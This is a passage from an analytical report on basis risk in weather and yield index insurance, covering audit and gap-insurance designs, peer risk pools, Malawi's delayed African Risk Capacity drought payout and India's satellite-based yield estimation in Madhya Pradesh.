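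The network performed well in years it had not seen, which is good evidence against severe overfitting. But the test period covered only about 14 years, and neighbouring counties had much the same weather in each of them. Chen and colleagues also applied a network trained on Illinois to three neighbouring states. The spread of wealth fell by 36 percent in Illinois, 25 percent in Indiana, and 19 percent in Iowa and Missouri, so the neighbouring states got roughly half to two-thirds of the benefit seen in Illinois.

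All these figures rest on county average harvests, so a real farmer would benefit less.

Boonen and colleagues tried a convolutional network on soybeans in Iowa. This type of network keeps the weather data arranged as a grid of variables and dates, so it can use patterns across neighbouring dates. Its payouts were smoother and had less basis risk than those of a standard network. Their model of the insurance market also shows that farmers may not receive the benefit. It assumes a single insurer, and the better index brought that insurer's profits closer to what it could earn by insuring actual losses. Profits rose further when the insurer could use more flexible pricing.

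One index often has to serve people with very different losses. *Federated Learning for the Design of Parametric Insurance Indices* (2026) considers this problem for producers of renewable energy. In federated learning, each participant fits a model to its own data and shares the model instead of the data. The method then combines these models into a common index. A better index can bring payouts closer to losses once the trigger is reached, and it can make the trigger more likely to be reached when producers have serious losses.

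A payout that depends on 72 variables is also harder to explain than one that depends on a rain gauge. Chen and colleagues suggest a contract that pays the larger of two amounts, one from a simple formula and the other from the network. Gao and colleagues note that many proposed methods are too complex for insurers to use.

### Measuring the harvest instead

The alternative to modelling the weather's effects is an area-yield index, which uses the average yield in a zone. It tracks individual farms best when the zone is small, but farmers can also manipulate the index more easily in a small zone, because each of them has more influence on the average.

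Shenoy and Korb, in *The Market Potential for Area–Yield Crop Insurance*, estimated how small the zones would have to be for maize in Ghana. They had no yields for individual farms, so they used harvests from 138 districts between 2006 and 2011 to fit a model of how closely yields in nearby places move together. The model divides the country into squares 9 kilometres on a side. In the model, a square's good and bad years are unrelated to those of squares more than 27 kilometres away.

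Shenoy and Korb measured basis risk as the share of the variation in a square's yield that the index leaves uninsured, and assumed a share of 67 percent for rainfall insurance. An area-yield index matched that share only if its zone was no larger than about 34 by 34 kilometres, or roughly 5,000 maize-growing households. The limit rose to 40 by 40 kilometres, or 7,000 households, if every square had its own zone centred on it, because farms near the edge of an ordinary zone have less in common with the zone's average. Shenoy and Korb think it would be difficult for thousands of farmers to manipulate an index together, so they see room for area-yield insurance to improve on rainfall insurance.

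The limit depends heavily on the 67 percent. Shenoy and Korb derive it from a correlation of about 0.33 between rainfall and yields. But the share explained is the square of the correlation, so by their own definition rainfall insurance would leave 89 percent uninsured, as Stigler and Lobell found in Kenya. With that figure, a rough calculation using their model puts the limit at about 70 by 70 kilometres, or some 20,000 households. Both an index for a zone that large and the rainfall index it replaced would be poor.

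Another of their assumptions, that each 9-kilometre square is a single farm, works in the opposite direction. Shenoy and Korb point out that yields vary a great deal within such a square, so area-yield insurance would need smaller zones to compete with weather insurance aimed at individual plots. Six years of district data are not enough to determine where the limit lies.

Farms in the same zone don't have to receive the same payouts. Maier and Scherer simulated 50 farms insured against a fall in their combined harvest and calculated the best payout for each. When the combined harvest was very low, a farm in the centre of the area was due much more than another, presumably because its own harvest followed the total more closely. To set payouts this way, an insurer would need to know how each farm's harvest relates to the total, and most insurers of smallholders don't have that information.

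### What a perfect index would still miss

Even a perfect area index leaves idiosyncratic losses uncovered, and in Marsabit these made up most of the severe-loss risk that remained after insurance. *Risk, Agricultural Production, and Weather Index Insurance in Village India* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion from 11,942 observations of individual plots. The study attributes most of the variation in yields to differences between plots and to events that affected only one of them, with a small role for the seasons that farmers share. (Some of those differences are permanent. A plot with poor soil produces less every year, but this isn't a risk that anyone needs to insure.)

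Dividing a zone into smaller ones turns some individual losses into shared ones, but it makes measuring yields more expensive. If an insurer divides a zone into four and needs the same number of sample plots in each new zone to get a reliable average, it has to harvest and weigh four times as many plots, while the same farmers pay the premiums. Stigler and Lobell see promise in satellite yield estimates because they could make small zones much cheaper, but in their Kenyan data the estimates matched field measurements only loosely.

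The cost is easier to bear on large farms. Each of the German wheat farms had more than 1,000 hectares, so its premiums could pay for a contract fitted to that farm. The hypothetical groundnut farmer pays 300 rupees for one acre, which leaves very little for better measurement. Kodama and colleagues concluded that minimising basis risk in Zambia wouldn't be worth the cost.

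## Can a second check or a backstop catch what the index misses?

An insurer can keep a poor index and add a second check or a backstop for the seasons when it fails, instead of paying for a better index. Measuring the area's harvest corrects design error, but it doesn't help a farmer who did worse than the neighbours. Only people close enough to see that farmer's loss can cover it cheaply.

Any step that looks at harvests also brings back some of the inspection costs and incentive problems that an index avoids.

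### Two triggers for cotton in Mali

Ghada Elabed and colleagues describe a contract for cotton growers in southern Mali in a 2014 brief for I4, an index insurance research programme hosted at the University of California, Davis. The company that buys the cotton already records production, so yield data cost the insurer little.

The researchers first proposed to base payouts on the average yield of a zone of about ten village cooperatives. The cooperatives' leaders objected that a village could have a terrible harvest while the zone's average was near normal, and they wanted a village index instead. But a village cooperative has only 20 to 30 members, many of them related, who could agree to underreport their yields, neglect the crop or sell their fertiliser. The researchers thought no insurer was likely to take that risk.

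Under their compromise, the contract pays when the village average falls below its own trigger, such as 750 kilograms a hectare, but only if the zone average is also below a higher trigger of 900. The zone condition is meant to block payments when only one village reports a bad harvest.

Suppose ten villages grow equal areas of cotton and normally harvest 1,000 kilograms a hectare. If one village hides half its crop, its yield falls to 500 but the zone average falls only to 950, so it receives no payout. In a season when all ten would have harvested 940, hiding half its crop lowers the zone average to 893, and the village receives a payout. The zone trigger removes the incentive to hide crops in good years, but some of that incentive remains in mediocre years.

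By the researchers' calculations, a village with low yields would go unpaid 45 percent of the time under the zone contract and 7 percent under the two-trigger contract, at the same premium. The premium can stay the same because the two-trigger contract saves the money that the zone contract pays to villages with good harvests whenever the zone average is low. The remaining 7 percent are cases where a village's harvest fails while its zone does well, which is what the leaders had worried about. A farmer whose crop fails while the village does well also receives nothing.

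Sales began in 2011. The researchers set village triggers between 264 and 913 kilograms to keep the price the same everywhere, so villages received very different guarantees. They offered the contract to 58 cooperatives at 50, 75 or 100 percent of the fair premium, and 16 bought it. In an earlier simulation based on games with 331 farmers, take-up was 40 percent higher than for a single-trigger contract at the same price. The researchers couldn't confirm this in the trial because they didn't sell a single-trigger contract. A military coup in March 2012 ended the project in Mali, and they moved it to Burkina Faso.

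### A satellite index with an audit on request

Most crops don't have a single buyer who records every harvest. For these, an insurer could base payouts on a satellite index and measure yields only when farmers say the index is wrong. Flatnes, Carter and Mercovich (2018), in *Improving the quality of index insurance with a satellite-based conditional audit contract*, simulated this for rice in north-eastern Tanzania. They asked 323 farmers to recall their harvests from 2003 to 2012, grouped the fields into ten zones, and fitted satellite measures of plant growth to 74 zone averages of these harvests.

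The satellite model explained 42 percent of the variation. It recognised most bad seasons but estimated their severity poorly. Of the 25 cases where a zone lost more than 5 percent of its usual yield, the model classed only three as good seasons. But in the four cases where the loss was above 25 percent, it never predicted a loss of more than 20 percent. One possible reason is that a rice plant short of water loses grain before it loses leaves, so the field still looks green.

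Under the proposed contract, farmers can request an audit if the zone's actual loss exceeds the satellite payout by more than a set margin. An inspector then cuts and weighs the crop on sample plots. If the audit finds a larger loss, the insurer pays the measured amount and the cost of the audit. Otherwise, the farmers pay for it. Without the margin, audits over trivial differences could cost farmers more than they gained. With a margin of 15 percent of the normal yield, farmers in the two worst cases on record would have received full compensation.

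In the simulation, an audit costs 2 percent of the sum insured, or about a third of the fair premium. On average, moderately cautious farmers would pay 12 percent more than the fair premium for the satellite contract and 22 percent more for the version with audits. Flatnes and colleagues also calculated how many farmers would benefit after paying another 1 percent of the sum insured to cover the insurer's expenses.

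| Contract | Who measures the harvest, and when | Farmers who would benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Area yield | Inspectors, every season | 16% |
| Satellite only | Nobody | 27% |
| Satellite with audit | Inspectors, after a justified request | 36% |

(The paper's abstract gives 22 percent for the satellite contract, but the main text gives 27.)

These figures assume that farmers know their zone's average yield exactly and request an audit whenever the contract allows it. The researchers also tested the satellite model on the same 74 averages they had used to fit it. Even measuring a zone's average accurately does little for a farmer with an unusual loss. After paying the premium, a farmer who lost everything would receive on average 19 percent of a normal harvest from an area-yield contract, slightly less from the audited one, and 7 percent from the satellite contract alone.

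### Will farmers ask for the audit?

*Bundling Genetic and Financial Technologies for More Resilient and Productive Small-scale Agriculture* (Boucher, Carter and colleagues, 2021) reports on a trial in Mozambique and Tanzania that included an audit clause. Farmers bought drought-tolerant maize seed with insurance that replaced the seed if the estimated area yield fell below 60 percent of its historical average. The insurance also paid if too little rain fell early in the season. According to AMA Innovation Lab's *An Audit Rule to Protect Farmers in Case an Insurance Index Fails*, the researchers expected the index in Tanzania to miss severe losses 13 percent of the time. Farmers who thought the index was wrong could complain by text message. If more than 30 percent complained, the insurer had to measure the harvest.

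Audits led to several payouts. But Boucher and colleagues had the impression that farmers were generally reluctant to complain, even though the text line in Mozambique was free. In the second year, they also asked government extension agents to check the satellite estimates.

Reluctance to complain does more harm when an audit happens only if enough farmers complain. If every farmer in an area loses the crop but only one in four sends a message, there is no audit. An audit benefits everyone in the area, so each farmer also has a reason to leave the complaint to someone else.

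Index Insurance Forum reports that a project in Ethiopia used other satellite products, rather than complaints, to identify places where the index might have failed, so that experts could concentrate on those. This saves time, but two satellite products can miss the same loss. For example, a field of green plants with empty grain may look healthy in both.

### The cost of an audit per policy

Morsink and colleagues counted 148 catastrophic product-years for the Indian weather products described earlier, and 75 of them brought no significant payout. There were also 1,481 better product-years with no significant payout, in which farmers might request an audit and lose.

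Suppose each product covers an area with 200 policies like the invented groundnut contract, each with a premium of 300 rupees and a maximum payout of 2,000. An audit costs 20,000 rupees, or 100 per policy, and always measures the area's average yield correctly. If it confirms a catastrophe, every policyholder receives the full 2,000 rupees.

In the middle case, farmers request audits in 60 percent of the missed catastrophes and 5 percent of the better years without a payout, which produces 45 justified audits and 74 unjustified ones. The 119 audits cost 11,900 rupees per policy over 2,430 product-years, or about 5 rupees a season. The 45 extra payouts cost another 37 rupees a season, so the premium has to rise by at least 42 rupees. The share of catastrophes without a significant payout falls from 51 to 20 percent.

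| Farmers' behaviour | Audits requested in missed catastrophes | Audits requested in better years without a payout | Missed catastrophes recovered | Audit cost per policy per season | Extra payouts per policy per season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 20% | 1% | 15 of 75 | Rs 1 | Rs 12 |
| Middle case | 60% | 5% | 45 of 75 | Rs 5 | Rs 37 |
| Eager | 100% | 50% | 75 of 75 | Rs 34 | Rs 62 |

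In the middle case, most of the extra premium goes to farmers who have lost their crops. But this depends on spreading the cost of each audit over 200 policies. With only 20 buyers in the area, the audits would cost 49 rupees per policy. Basis risk reduces demand, and a scheme with few customers can't easily afford the audits that might attract more.

Charging farmers for failed audits discourages frivolous requests, but how much depends on how many farmers share the bill. If all 200 policyholders share it, each risks 100 rupees to gain 2,000, and a request is worthwhile when its chance of success is above about 5 percent. A farmer who had to pay all 20,000 rupees would need to be more than 90 percent sure of success.

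Estimates for a real scheme in Zambia also suggest that audits could help. IRI found that with yield audits, the insurance would cover between 50 and 60 percent of the past risks farmers reported, up from about 30 percent. The value of claims would rise by about 25 percent, so farmers or the government would have to pay correspondingly more. The agriculture ministry could do many of the audit tasks as part of its existing crop survey.

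### Gap insurance

Gap insurance pays when a loss occurs and the index doesn't trigger a payout. Ethiopian farmers received a version of it in 2012 as part of a rainfall policy for wheat and haricot beans. They could petition for inspectors to measure yields in their district, and the policy would pay if the average yield was below the trigger.

Farmers at one site soon used this right for both crops. According to AMA Innovation Lab's *Addressing the Challenges of Basis Risk in Index Insurance Using Gap Insurance*, inspectors measured both yields on time, but neither was low enough for a payment. The farmers may have misjudged the harvest, or the petitioners may have had losses that their neighbours didn't share. Either way, somebody had to pay for two inspections that didn't lead to a payout.

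Clarke considers a simpler kind of gap insurance that would pay the individual farmer and could be as small as a refund of the premium. The most cautious buyers refuse ordinary index insurance because it makes their worst outcome worse. Clarke argues that refunding the premium after a loss the index missed would lead them to buy full cover.

The earlier example of a farmer with wealth of 150 shows why. Full cover cost 40 at a multiple of 1.2 and left the farmer with 10 in the worst case. If the insurer also refunds the premium P after a missed loss, it has to charge P = 1.2 × (33.3 + P/9), which raises the premium to about 46.

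| Outcome | Seasons in nine | Without insurance | Full cover | Full cover with refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loss, no payout | 5 | 150 | 110 | 104 |
| Loss and payout | 2 | 50 | 110 | 104 |
| Loss, no payout | 1 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Payout, no loss | 1 | 150 | 210 | 204 |

With the refund, the worst outcome is 50, the same as without insurance, but it occurs in one season in nine instead of three in nine. Someone who looked only at the worst outcome would be indifferent, but an extremely cautious person who also cares how often it happens would buy full cover. If the insurer paid even slightly more than the refund and charged for it, the worst outcome would also improve.

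Someone still has to verify that the farmer suffered a loss. For the groundnut policy, a farm visit could cost more than the 300-rupee refund. A farmer might also claim a loss that didn't happen, though such a small refund gives farmers little reason to neglect a good crop. Clarke finds it hard to imagine a formal insurer offering this cover cheaply and suggests leaving it to local groups that already know who lost what.

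### Letting neighbours share the difference

Clarke (2011), in *Insurance Design for Developing Countries*, develops this idea into a contract between an insurer and a group of farmers. The members help each other with small or individual losses, and the insurer protects the group against a large total loss. In its simplest form, the contract combines an index payment I with a payment for total losses above an agreed deductible D:

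group payout = max(I, total loss − D)

Suppose ten farmers lose 12,000 rupees between them and have agreed to bear the first 4,000. Under the contract, the insurer owes them 8,000. If the rainfall index has already triggered a payment of 3,000, the insurer inspects the farms and pays another 5,000. If the index payment was 9,000, the insurer owes nothing more and doesn't need to inspect the farms.

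The group decides how to divide the money, so the insurer doesn't have to judge individual claims. But the insurer can't rely on the group's own report of its total loss, because all the members gain from exaggerating it. The payout rises by no more than the loss does, so the group can't profit by deliberately destroying crops. Members could still gain by working less on a field once they expected the insurer to cover any further loss.

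Mexico has made large-scale use of group insurance that doesn't rely on an index. Farmers there form self-insurance funds, which must buy protection against large total losses. In 2004 the state reinsurer sold this cover to 242 funds with more than 70,000 members. By then, payouts since the scheme began had totaled 57.7 percent of premiums, below the 75 percent at which the reinsurer would break even.

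Sharing also makes ordinary index insurance more useful. When a drought triggers payouts for a whole village, a farmer with a good harvest can pass some of the money to one who lost everything. Dercon, Hill and colleagues (2014), in *Offering rainfall insurance to informal insurance groups*, tested this idea in a field experiment in Ethiopia. Some group leaders received training that emphasised sharing basis risk, while others learned about different aspects of insurance. Take-up was considerably higher among members of the groups whose leaders had learned about sharing.

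Another Ethiopian trial sold insurance through iddirs, traditional societies that help members pay for funerals. *Insuring against the Weather* (Berhane, Clarke and colleagues, 2013) found that selling it this way increased take-up when the societies had agreed in advance how to share the money. The insurance also strengthened the sharing that members already practised. According to Flatnes and colleagues, a randomised experiment in India by Mobarak and Rosenzweig found that basis risk reduced demand, but informal sharing partly offset this.

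Higher take-up doesn't show how much of a missed loss the neighbours replaced. Sharing could help substantially, since Carter and colleagues cite estimates that individual losses account for 42 percent of yield risk in northern Nigeria and 46 percent in Burkina Faso. But it can't help much when the index misses a disaster that hits everyone. In Angela's village, the flood ruined every farm and triggered no payouts, so the neighbours had nothing to share.

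Members may also break their promises. Once the harvest is in, a lucky farmer has no immediate reason to give money to an unlucky one. Clarke suggests that an insurer could enforce the agreement by threatening to deny members future financial services, but it would then have to find out who broke the rules.

### Photographs as evidence

Picture-based insurance uses farmers' photographs of their own fields as evidence of damage. An assessor can examine them without visiting the farm. Unlike an area audit, this can detect a loss that affected only one farmer. Boucher and colleagues also used imaging software in their audits, but to estimate an area's average yield.

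Photographs bring back the incentive problems of ordinary insurance because the payout depends on the farmer's own field. A farmer could photograph a neighbour's dead crop or neglect part of a field. Location data and regular pictures from sowing onwards would make substitution harder, but neglect can still look like bad luck. Some losses are also hard to see in a photograph, such as empty grain on a green plant. Farmers who can't afford a suitable phone, or who stop sending pictures halfway through the season, may have no evidence of their losses.

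### Pools for the remaining mismatch

A peer-to-peer pool turns neighbourly sharing into a formula. Niakh, Bassière and colleagues (2025), in *Peer-to-Peer Basis Risk Management for Renewable Production Parametric Insurance*, designed one for solar farms, whose losses arise when they produce less electricity than forecast the day before. A weather index first triggers a payout fitted to each farm. The pool then adds up the differences between losses and payouts and divides the total S among the members:

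farm's share = (variance of its own mismatch ÷ sum of all members' variances) × S

Suppose one of two similar farms has an uncovered loss of €300 and the other received €100 too much. Their net loss is €200, so each should bear €100. To get there, the second farm pays the first €200, which turns its €100 gain into a €100 loss. Members have to accept such transfers before they know who will be overpaid.

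In a simulation of 50 farms in southern Germany, the insurance and the pool together reduced the volatility of losses by 55 percent. The formula assumes that the farms' mismatches are independent of each other once the index is known. If so, pooling 50 similar farms would reduce the standard deviation of each farm's mismatch by 86 percent. If every pair of mismatches had a correlation of 0.3, the reduction would be only 44 percent. Design error creates this kind of correlation because when an index underestimates a shared loss, most members are short of money at the same time.

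The pool also operates only when the index has passed its trigger, so if the index misses a farm's loss completely, the other members owe that farm nothing. Niakh and colleagues could extend the pool to days when the index has not passed its trigger, but farms would then have to contribute without having received a payout.

Electricity meters make a solar farm's output easy to verify, whereas a pool of smallholders would need someone to measure each member's harvest every time the index triggered a payout. Close neighbours could do that cheaply, but they tend to suffer the same droughts and floods. A pool of strangers who live far apart would spread the risk better but would need inspectors.

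## How are errors in the model behind an index found and corrected?

An audit clause in a contract settles in advance who can challenge the index and how. Many contracts have no such clause, and an index that comes from a model is harder to challenge because one wrong assumption can make the result wrong even if every measurement is correct. In Malawi, the government almost lost its drought payout because of a mistake about which variety of maize farmers grew. In India, farmers and officials are still arguing over one state's satellite-based harvest estimates.

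### From rainfall to a payout in Malawi

African Risk Capacity (ARC) is an African Union agency whose insurance company sells drought cover to governments. Malawi paid it a premium of $4.7 million for the 2015/16 growing season. Reeves (2017), in *The wrong model for resilience*, a report for the charity ActionAid, explains how ARC's model worked out what the policy owed:

1. Satellites estimate the rainfall in each ten-day period.
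2. The model adds water left in the soil and compares the total with what maize needs at that stage. This produces an index of how far the season met the crop's water needs.
3. A district counts as affected by drought if its index is below the median of the previous five seasons.
4. In those districts, the model uses fixed data on how vulnerable people are to turn the water shortage into a number of people affected.
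5. It multiplies that number by the cost of helping each person, which was $42 in Malawi.

The policy covered roughly 27 percent of the modelled cost above a threshold of $58.58 million, up to a maximum of $30 million. With C for the modelled cost in millions of dollars:

payout = min(30, 0.27 × max(0, C − 58.58))

At $42 a person, the model had to count about 1.39 million people before Malawi received anything.

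The president declared a state of emergency in April 2016. In May, the government's assessment committee, supported by UN agencies and charities, estimated that 6.5 million people would need food aid. The model's estimate was 20,594, which implied a cost of less than $1 million, so the policy paid nothing. The model also located them in the centre of the country, while the committee's field studies found the worst hunger in the south.

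The two counts measured slightly different things. The committee included people who were hungry because of high food prices or earlier bad seasons, while the model was meant to count only those affected by that season's lack of rain. Some of the hunger, like Angela's flood, was therefore outside what the policy insured. But the committee's figure was more than 300 times the model's, which is hard to explain by definitions alone.

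### The wrong maize

ARC first checked the model and, according to its account in Artemis' *African Risk Capacity in $8m parametric insurance payout to Malawi*, found that it had worked as designed and that the satellite rainfall data agreed with readings from the ground. ARC and researchers from a Malawian agricultural university then surveyed households. They found that many farmers had switched to maize that ripens in 90 days, whereas the model assumed varieties that take 120 to 140 days. Reeves puts the fast-ripening share at 60 percent of the maize planted.

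For example, suppose for simplicity that maize needs the same amount of water every day, the soil stores none, and the rain is good except for 30 dry days mid-season. A 130-day crop gets enough water on 100 days, which meets 77 percent of its needs. A 90-day crop gets enough on only 60 days, which meets 67 percent, and it ripens too soon to benefit from later rain.

When ARC corrected the crop in its model, the estimated number of people affected rose from 20,594 to about 2 million. ARC issued an amended policy and announced a payout in November 2016. Malawi received $8.1 million in January 2017, although it had planned to have the money in May 2016 and start distributing food by August. The government and the UN had estimated that the response would cost $395 million, so the payment covered about 2 percent of it. Even the maximum payout would have covered less than 8 percent.

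An interim ARC analysis cited by Reeves suggested that the mistake arose because the designers focused on matching the outcomes of past droughts. A model that fits the past well can still be wrong about the present if farmers have changed what they plant.

### ActionAid's criticism and ARC's reply

Reeves argues that the model's treatment of maize was only one of several faults. The model assumed that farmers sowed as soon as 20 millimetres of rain fell in ten days, even if a dry spell followed. It ignored the season's actual temperatures, although crops need more water when it is hot. And because most of the previous five seasons had been dry, the model treated only two districts as abnormally dry in 2015/16.

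In a closed presentation, ARC acknowledged several of these limitations. It said that such errors usually roughly cancel out, but that this time they had all pushed in the same direction, in a "perfect storm". In public, ARC maintained that nothing was wrong with the model itself, and said that data on the change of maize had not been available when it and the government chose the settings. Both positions are defensible if "the model" means only the formula, but the distinction makes little difference to a government waiting for money to buy food.

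The two sides also disagree on how the payout came about. A senior Malawian official told Reeves that ARC had refused to review its decision, so the government had to take the case to ARC's board. In September 2016, the finance minister told a newspaper that ARC had agreed to pay $4 million, about half the final amount. ARC denied any negotiation and said it had only agreed to change the crop in the policy, but it confirmed that it had no set procedure for reviewing payouts.

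ARC had tried switching the model to faster-ripening maize earlier in its investigation, and the result was still too low for a payout. The later calculation came out differently, and the reason remains unexplained. In May 2017, Reeves could find no published analysis of how different assumptions changed the number of people affected, so outsiders couldn't check what caused the difference.

Malawi received $3.4 million more in cash than it had paid. Reeves still calls the policy an effective economic loss, because late help costs much more than early help. Malawi didn't renew the policy for the following season.

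### How much a single setting matters

In late 2016, ARC's managers asked the World Bank to review the model. In *Risk Model Sensitivity & Robustness Analysis Framework & Application to Africa RiskView*, Bavandi (2017) changed one setting at a time and recalculated the cost of drought in Malawi for each season from 1984 to 2016, then tried combinations of changes. This tests how much the estimated cost depends on the settings, but not whether the estimate is right.

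In seasons with large losses, the modelled cost averaged $78 million. The settings that affected it most were the length of the crop's growing season, the rainfall that triggers sowing, and the amount of water the soil can hold. On average, plausible changes to these three moved the cost by up to about $60 million. When Bavandi combined changes, the cost stayed within $50 million of the original about two-thirds of the time.

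That margin is large compared with the policy's threshold. At a modelled cost of $78 million, Malawi would receive a payout of about $5 million. A cost $50 million lower would bring no payout, and one $50 million higher would bring about $19 million. Bavandi describes the figures as rough orders of magnitude because the review took only five days and the record is short.

The results support some of Reeves's criticisms more than others. The sowing rule had a large effect in bad years. Replacing the five-year benchmark with a ten- or fifteen-year one usually made much less difference, though it could have mattered in 2015/16, after a run of dry seasons. Reeves also expected that correcting more of the model's assumptions would further raise the estimated number of people affected, but Bavandi found that, across past seasons, most changes to the settings lowered the estimated losses.

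A review like this costs little, and ARC could have done it before selling the policy. It would have shown that a household survey was worth doing to find out which variety of maize farmers were growing, which the review alone couldn't reveal.

### India replaces crop cuttings with a model

India's national crop insurance scheme bases payouts on the average yield of an area, usually the land under a single village council. Officials have traditionally measured those yields through more than a million crop cuttings a year on sample plots. The work is slow, and critics say it is prone to errors and manipulation.

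In 2023 India's central government introduced the Yield Estimation System based on Technology (YES-TECH), which estimates yields from satellite images, weather data and models. The government told Parliament that it introduced the system to assess losses better and pay claims on time. The Press Information Bureau says the system has made settlement "faster, fairer, and more transparent".

States must give the new estimates a weight of at least 30 percent. If crop cuttings give a yield of 700 kilograms a hectare and the model gives 900, a state using the minimum weight would settle claims on a yield of 760. Madhya Pradesh uses a weight of 100 percent for soybean, paddy and wheat, so it would settle on 900.

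*Implementation of Yield Estimation System based on Technology (YES-TECH) in Madhya Pradesh* (Mahaur and Khurana, 2026) describes how the state estimates crop yields. A state science council maps where each crop is growing and collects satellite and weather data. Field agents record details such as crop height and soil moisture at about 131,000 marked points. For wheat, a model estimates how much sunlight the plants absorb and how much grain that should produce. For the monsoon crops, soybean and paddy, a machine-learning model relates past yields to satellite images, weather and soil. A national remote-sensing centre and a committee review the results before insurers use them.

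The government plans about 244,000 new rain gauges and weather stations, partly to improve yield estimates. Arora and Khurana (2026) report in *Weather Data Collection and Sharing Framework for Agriculture* that only 14,097 installations, old and new, were sending data to the national portal by March 2026. In October 2025, Madhya Pradesh was still choosing a company to install its share of the new equipment.

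### Why payouts fell in Madhya Pradesh

*Beyond the lens* (Mahaur and Khurana, 2026) describes Makhan Singh Mewada, a farmer in Sehore district who lost more than a third of his soybean crop to rain and animals in 2025. In August 2026, he had still not been paid or heard from the insurer. In Sehore and two neighbouring districts, claims paid for the monsoon season fell from 2.18 billion rupees in 2018 to 552 million in 2024. Farmers protested in several districts during 2024 and 2025. In September 2026, farmers rallied with more than 200 tractors in Bhopal district over satellite surveys and unpaid claims (*Over 200 Tractors Hit Roads As Farmers Rally Against Satellite-Based Crop Surveys*, Free Press Journal, 2026).

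Farmers say that satellites miss some losses. A soybean plant can look lush while its pods are empty, and a local agricultural officer confirmed several such cases. State officials blame farming methods or seed varieties, not the technology. That may explain the losses, but it doesn't answer the farmers' complaint, because weighing the beans would have revealed a poor harvest whatever the cause.

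Insurers blame the old crop cuttings. They say that large farmers used their influence to have officials record yields that were too low, which produced bigger payouts at the time but also lowered the threshold for later years. The threshold is the average of the best five of the last seven yields, multiplied by a coverage level such as 90 percent. The claim is then:

claim = (threshold − actual yield) ÷ threshold × sum insured

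Mahaur and Khurana give an example with a sum insured of 42,000 rupees a hectare and an actual yield of 750 kilograms. If past yields produce a threshold of 999 kilograms, the farmer receives about 10,470 rupees. If lower recorded yields reduce the threshold to 762 kilograms, the payout for the same harvest is only about 680 rupees. Small farmers who had no part in the false reports lose the money too.

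Errors in the current estimate can do as much damage. Insurers' remote-sensing teams told Mahaur and Khurana that errors of 20 to 30 percent were possible. With the threshold at 999 kilograms, overestimating the 750-kilogram harvest by 20 percent would cut the payout from 10,470 rupees to about 4,160, and overestimating it by 30 percent would cut the payout to about 1,010.

State officials also say that the machine-learning model reproduces errors in the crop cuttings used to train it. But if those cuttings understated yields, the model should tend to underestimate current harvests too, which would increase payouts. The officials' explanation therefore conflicts with the insurers', unless the old errors followed a more complicated pattern.

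Mahaur and Khurana conclude that claims fell mainly because of false reporting in the past. They base this on interviews with about 50 farmers in 13 villages, along with officials and insurers, many of whom independently described the manipulation. They didn't compare the model's estimates with newly weighed harvests, so they can't show how much of the fall came from low thresholds and how much from the model. Officials also say that recent seasons were better, which would reduce claims under any method.

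Many wheat and paddy farmers said they were paid sooner under the new system, and some paddy farmers in Jabalpur district received claims after years without any. Payouts are also not always small. IANS's *MP CM transfers Rs 1,460 crore crop insurance to farmers* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the state transferred 14.6 billion rupees to 1.05 million farmers for the 2025 monsoon season. The average was nearly 14,000 rupees each, though the money arrived well into the next growing season.

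Officials expect accuracy to improve as new estimates replace the old yields, but the old figures will take up to seven seasons to leave the threshold calculation. Training the model on its own earlier estimates won't correct it, because those estimates contain no new information about the harvest, so someone has to keep weighing crops. Down To Earth's *Can technology make India's crop insurance payouts more accurate?* (2026) reports that experts at a panel discussion also called for independent assessment of the estimates.

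### Who can reopen a result

Malawi's government could challenge ARC because it had its own national count of hungry people, made with UN support. It also had access to ARC's board, and the press and charities added pressure. Even so, eight months passed between the committee's assessment and the payment.

A soybean farmer in Madhya Pradesh is in a much weaker position. Payouts depend on the area's average yield, so empty pods in one field prove little unless someone also measures the neighbours' fields. Farmers told Mahaur and Khurana that they didn't know whom to ask about the data, and district officials said they often lacked the details themselves.

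Insurers, which pay the claims, can question a yield more easily than the farmers who receive the payments. Insurers run their own yield models, and the state's review committee may consider the results before it settles on a figure. When reported yields look abnormally high or low, the national rules also let an insurer check them against satellite or weather data in consultation with the state, as a minister told the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of India's parliament.

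### Changing the rule after the season

Correcting a model after a disaster can help a buyer whom the index has failed, but it also changes the terms of a policy the insurer has already sold. ARC had passed more than half of its drought risk for 2015/16 to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers. Kramer, Rusconi and Glauber (2020), in *Five Years of Regional Risk Pooling*, found that reinsurance didn't cover Malawi's revised payout, because the reinsurers' contracts still used the original settings. ARC had to pay it itself, which left less capital for other members' claims.

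Corrections after the event also tend to increase payouts, because a government that receives nothing in a drought will complain, but one that receives too much has no reason to. Suppose an insurer expects four payouts in 20 seasons, three correct and one a false alarm, and the model misses one drought. If buyers can challenge only the missed drought, the insurer makes five payouts instead of four, and premiums eventually have to rise by a quarter.

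A model with many uncertain settings also leaves room for bargaining, because after a missed drought the buyer and the insurer can each look for a plausible change that gives the payout decision they want. The survey gave ARC a good reason to change the model's maize setting, but no rule determined which other weaknesses in the model to correct at the same time. Germany, one of ARC's main funders, insisted in November 2016 that the case must not become a precedent for negotiating payouts.

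Kramer and colleagues think ARC was right to pay Malawi, but recommend that governments and ARC agree beforehand on what to do when the index appears to have failed. They also suggest updating the model during the season with farmers' actual sowing dates, possibly taken from smartphone photographs. Reinsurers would have to accept those updates, or ARC would again be paying on terms different from those of its reinsurance.

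For Madhya Pradesh, Mahaur and Khurana suggest temporarily replacing the distorted threshold with an "ideal yield" closer to what the land normally produces. If the state announced the change before sowing, insurers could include it in their prices. The change would raise premiums and wouldn't compensate farmers for claims already settled on the old threshold.

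## Can people manipulate an index or exploit its errors?

Insurers in Madhya Pradesh blame part of their trouble on large farmers who persuaded officials to record low yields. Farmers can't control the rain, but they can still exploit a rainfall index by tampering with the rain gauge, or by choosing when to buy insurance and which months to insure.

### Accuracy against control

To prevent moral hazard, an insurer has to base payouts on something the buyer can't affect, but such measures tend to track the buyer's loss poorly. Maples, Brorsen and Biermacher (2015) describe this trade-off in the American pasture programme. Forage is hard to measure, and ranchers who reported their own yields could exploit the insurance, so the programme uses rainfall instead, which may protect ranchers less well.

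Smaller index areas track individual losses better, but Jensen and colleagues' study of basis risk in Marsabit notes that they also make adverse selection and moral hazard more likely to return. The study suggests that there may be a best size, which depends on how widely neighbours share losses and on the cost of collecting data. *How Basis Risk and Spatiotemporal Adverse Selection Influence Demand for Index Insurance* (Jensen, Mude and Barrett, 2016) explains that the Kenyan designers used existing administrative divisions, which were large enough to make moral hazard negligible. The paper also reports a test for moral hazard, in which buying insurance had no detectable effect on the share of a household's animals that died that season.

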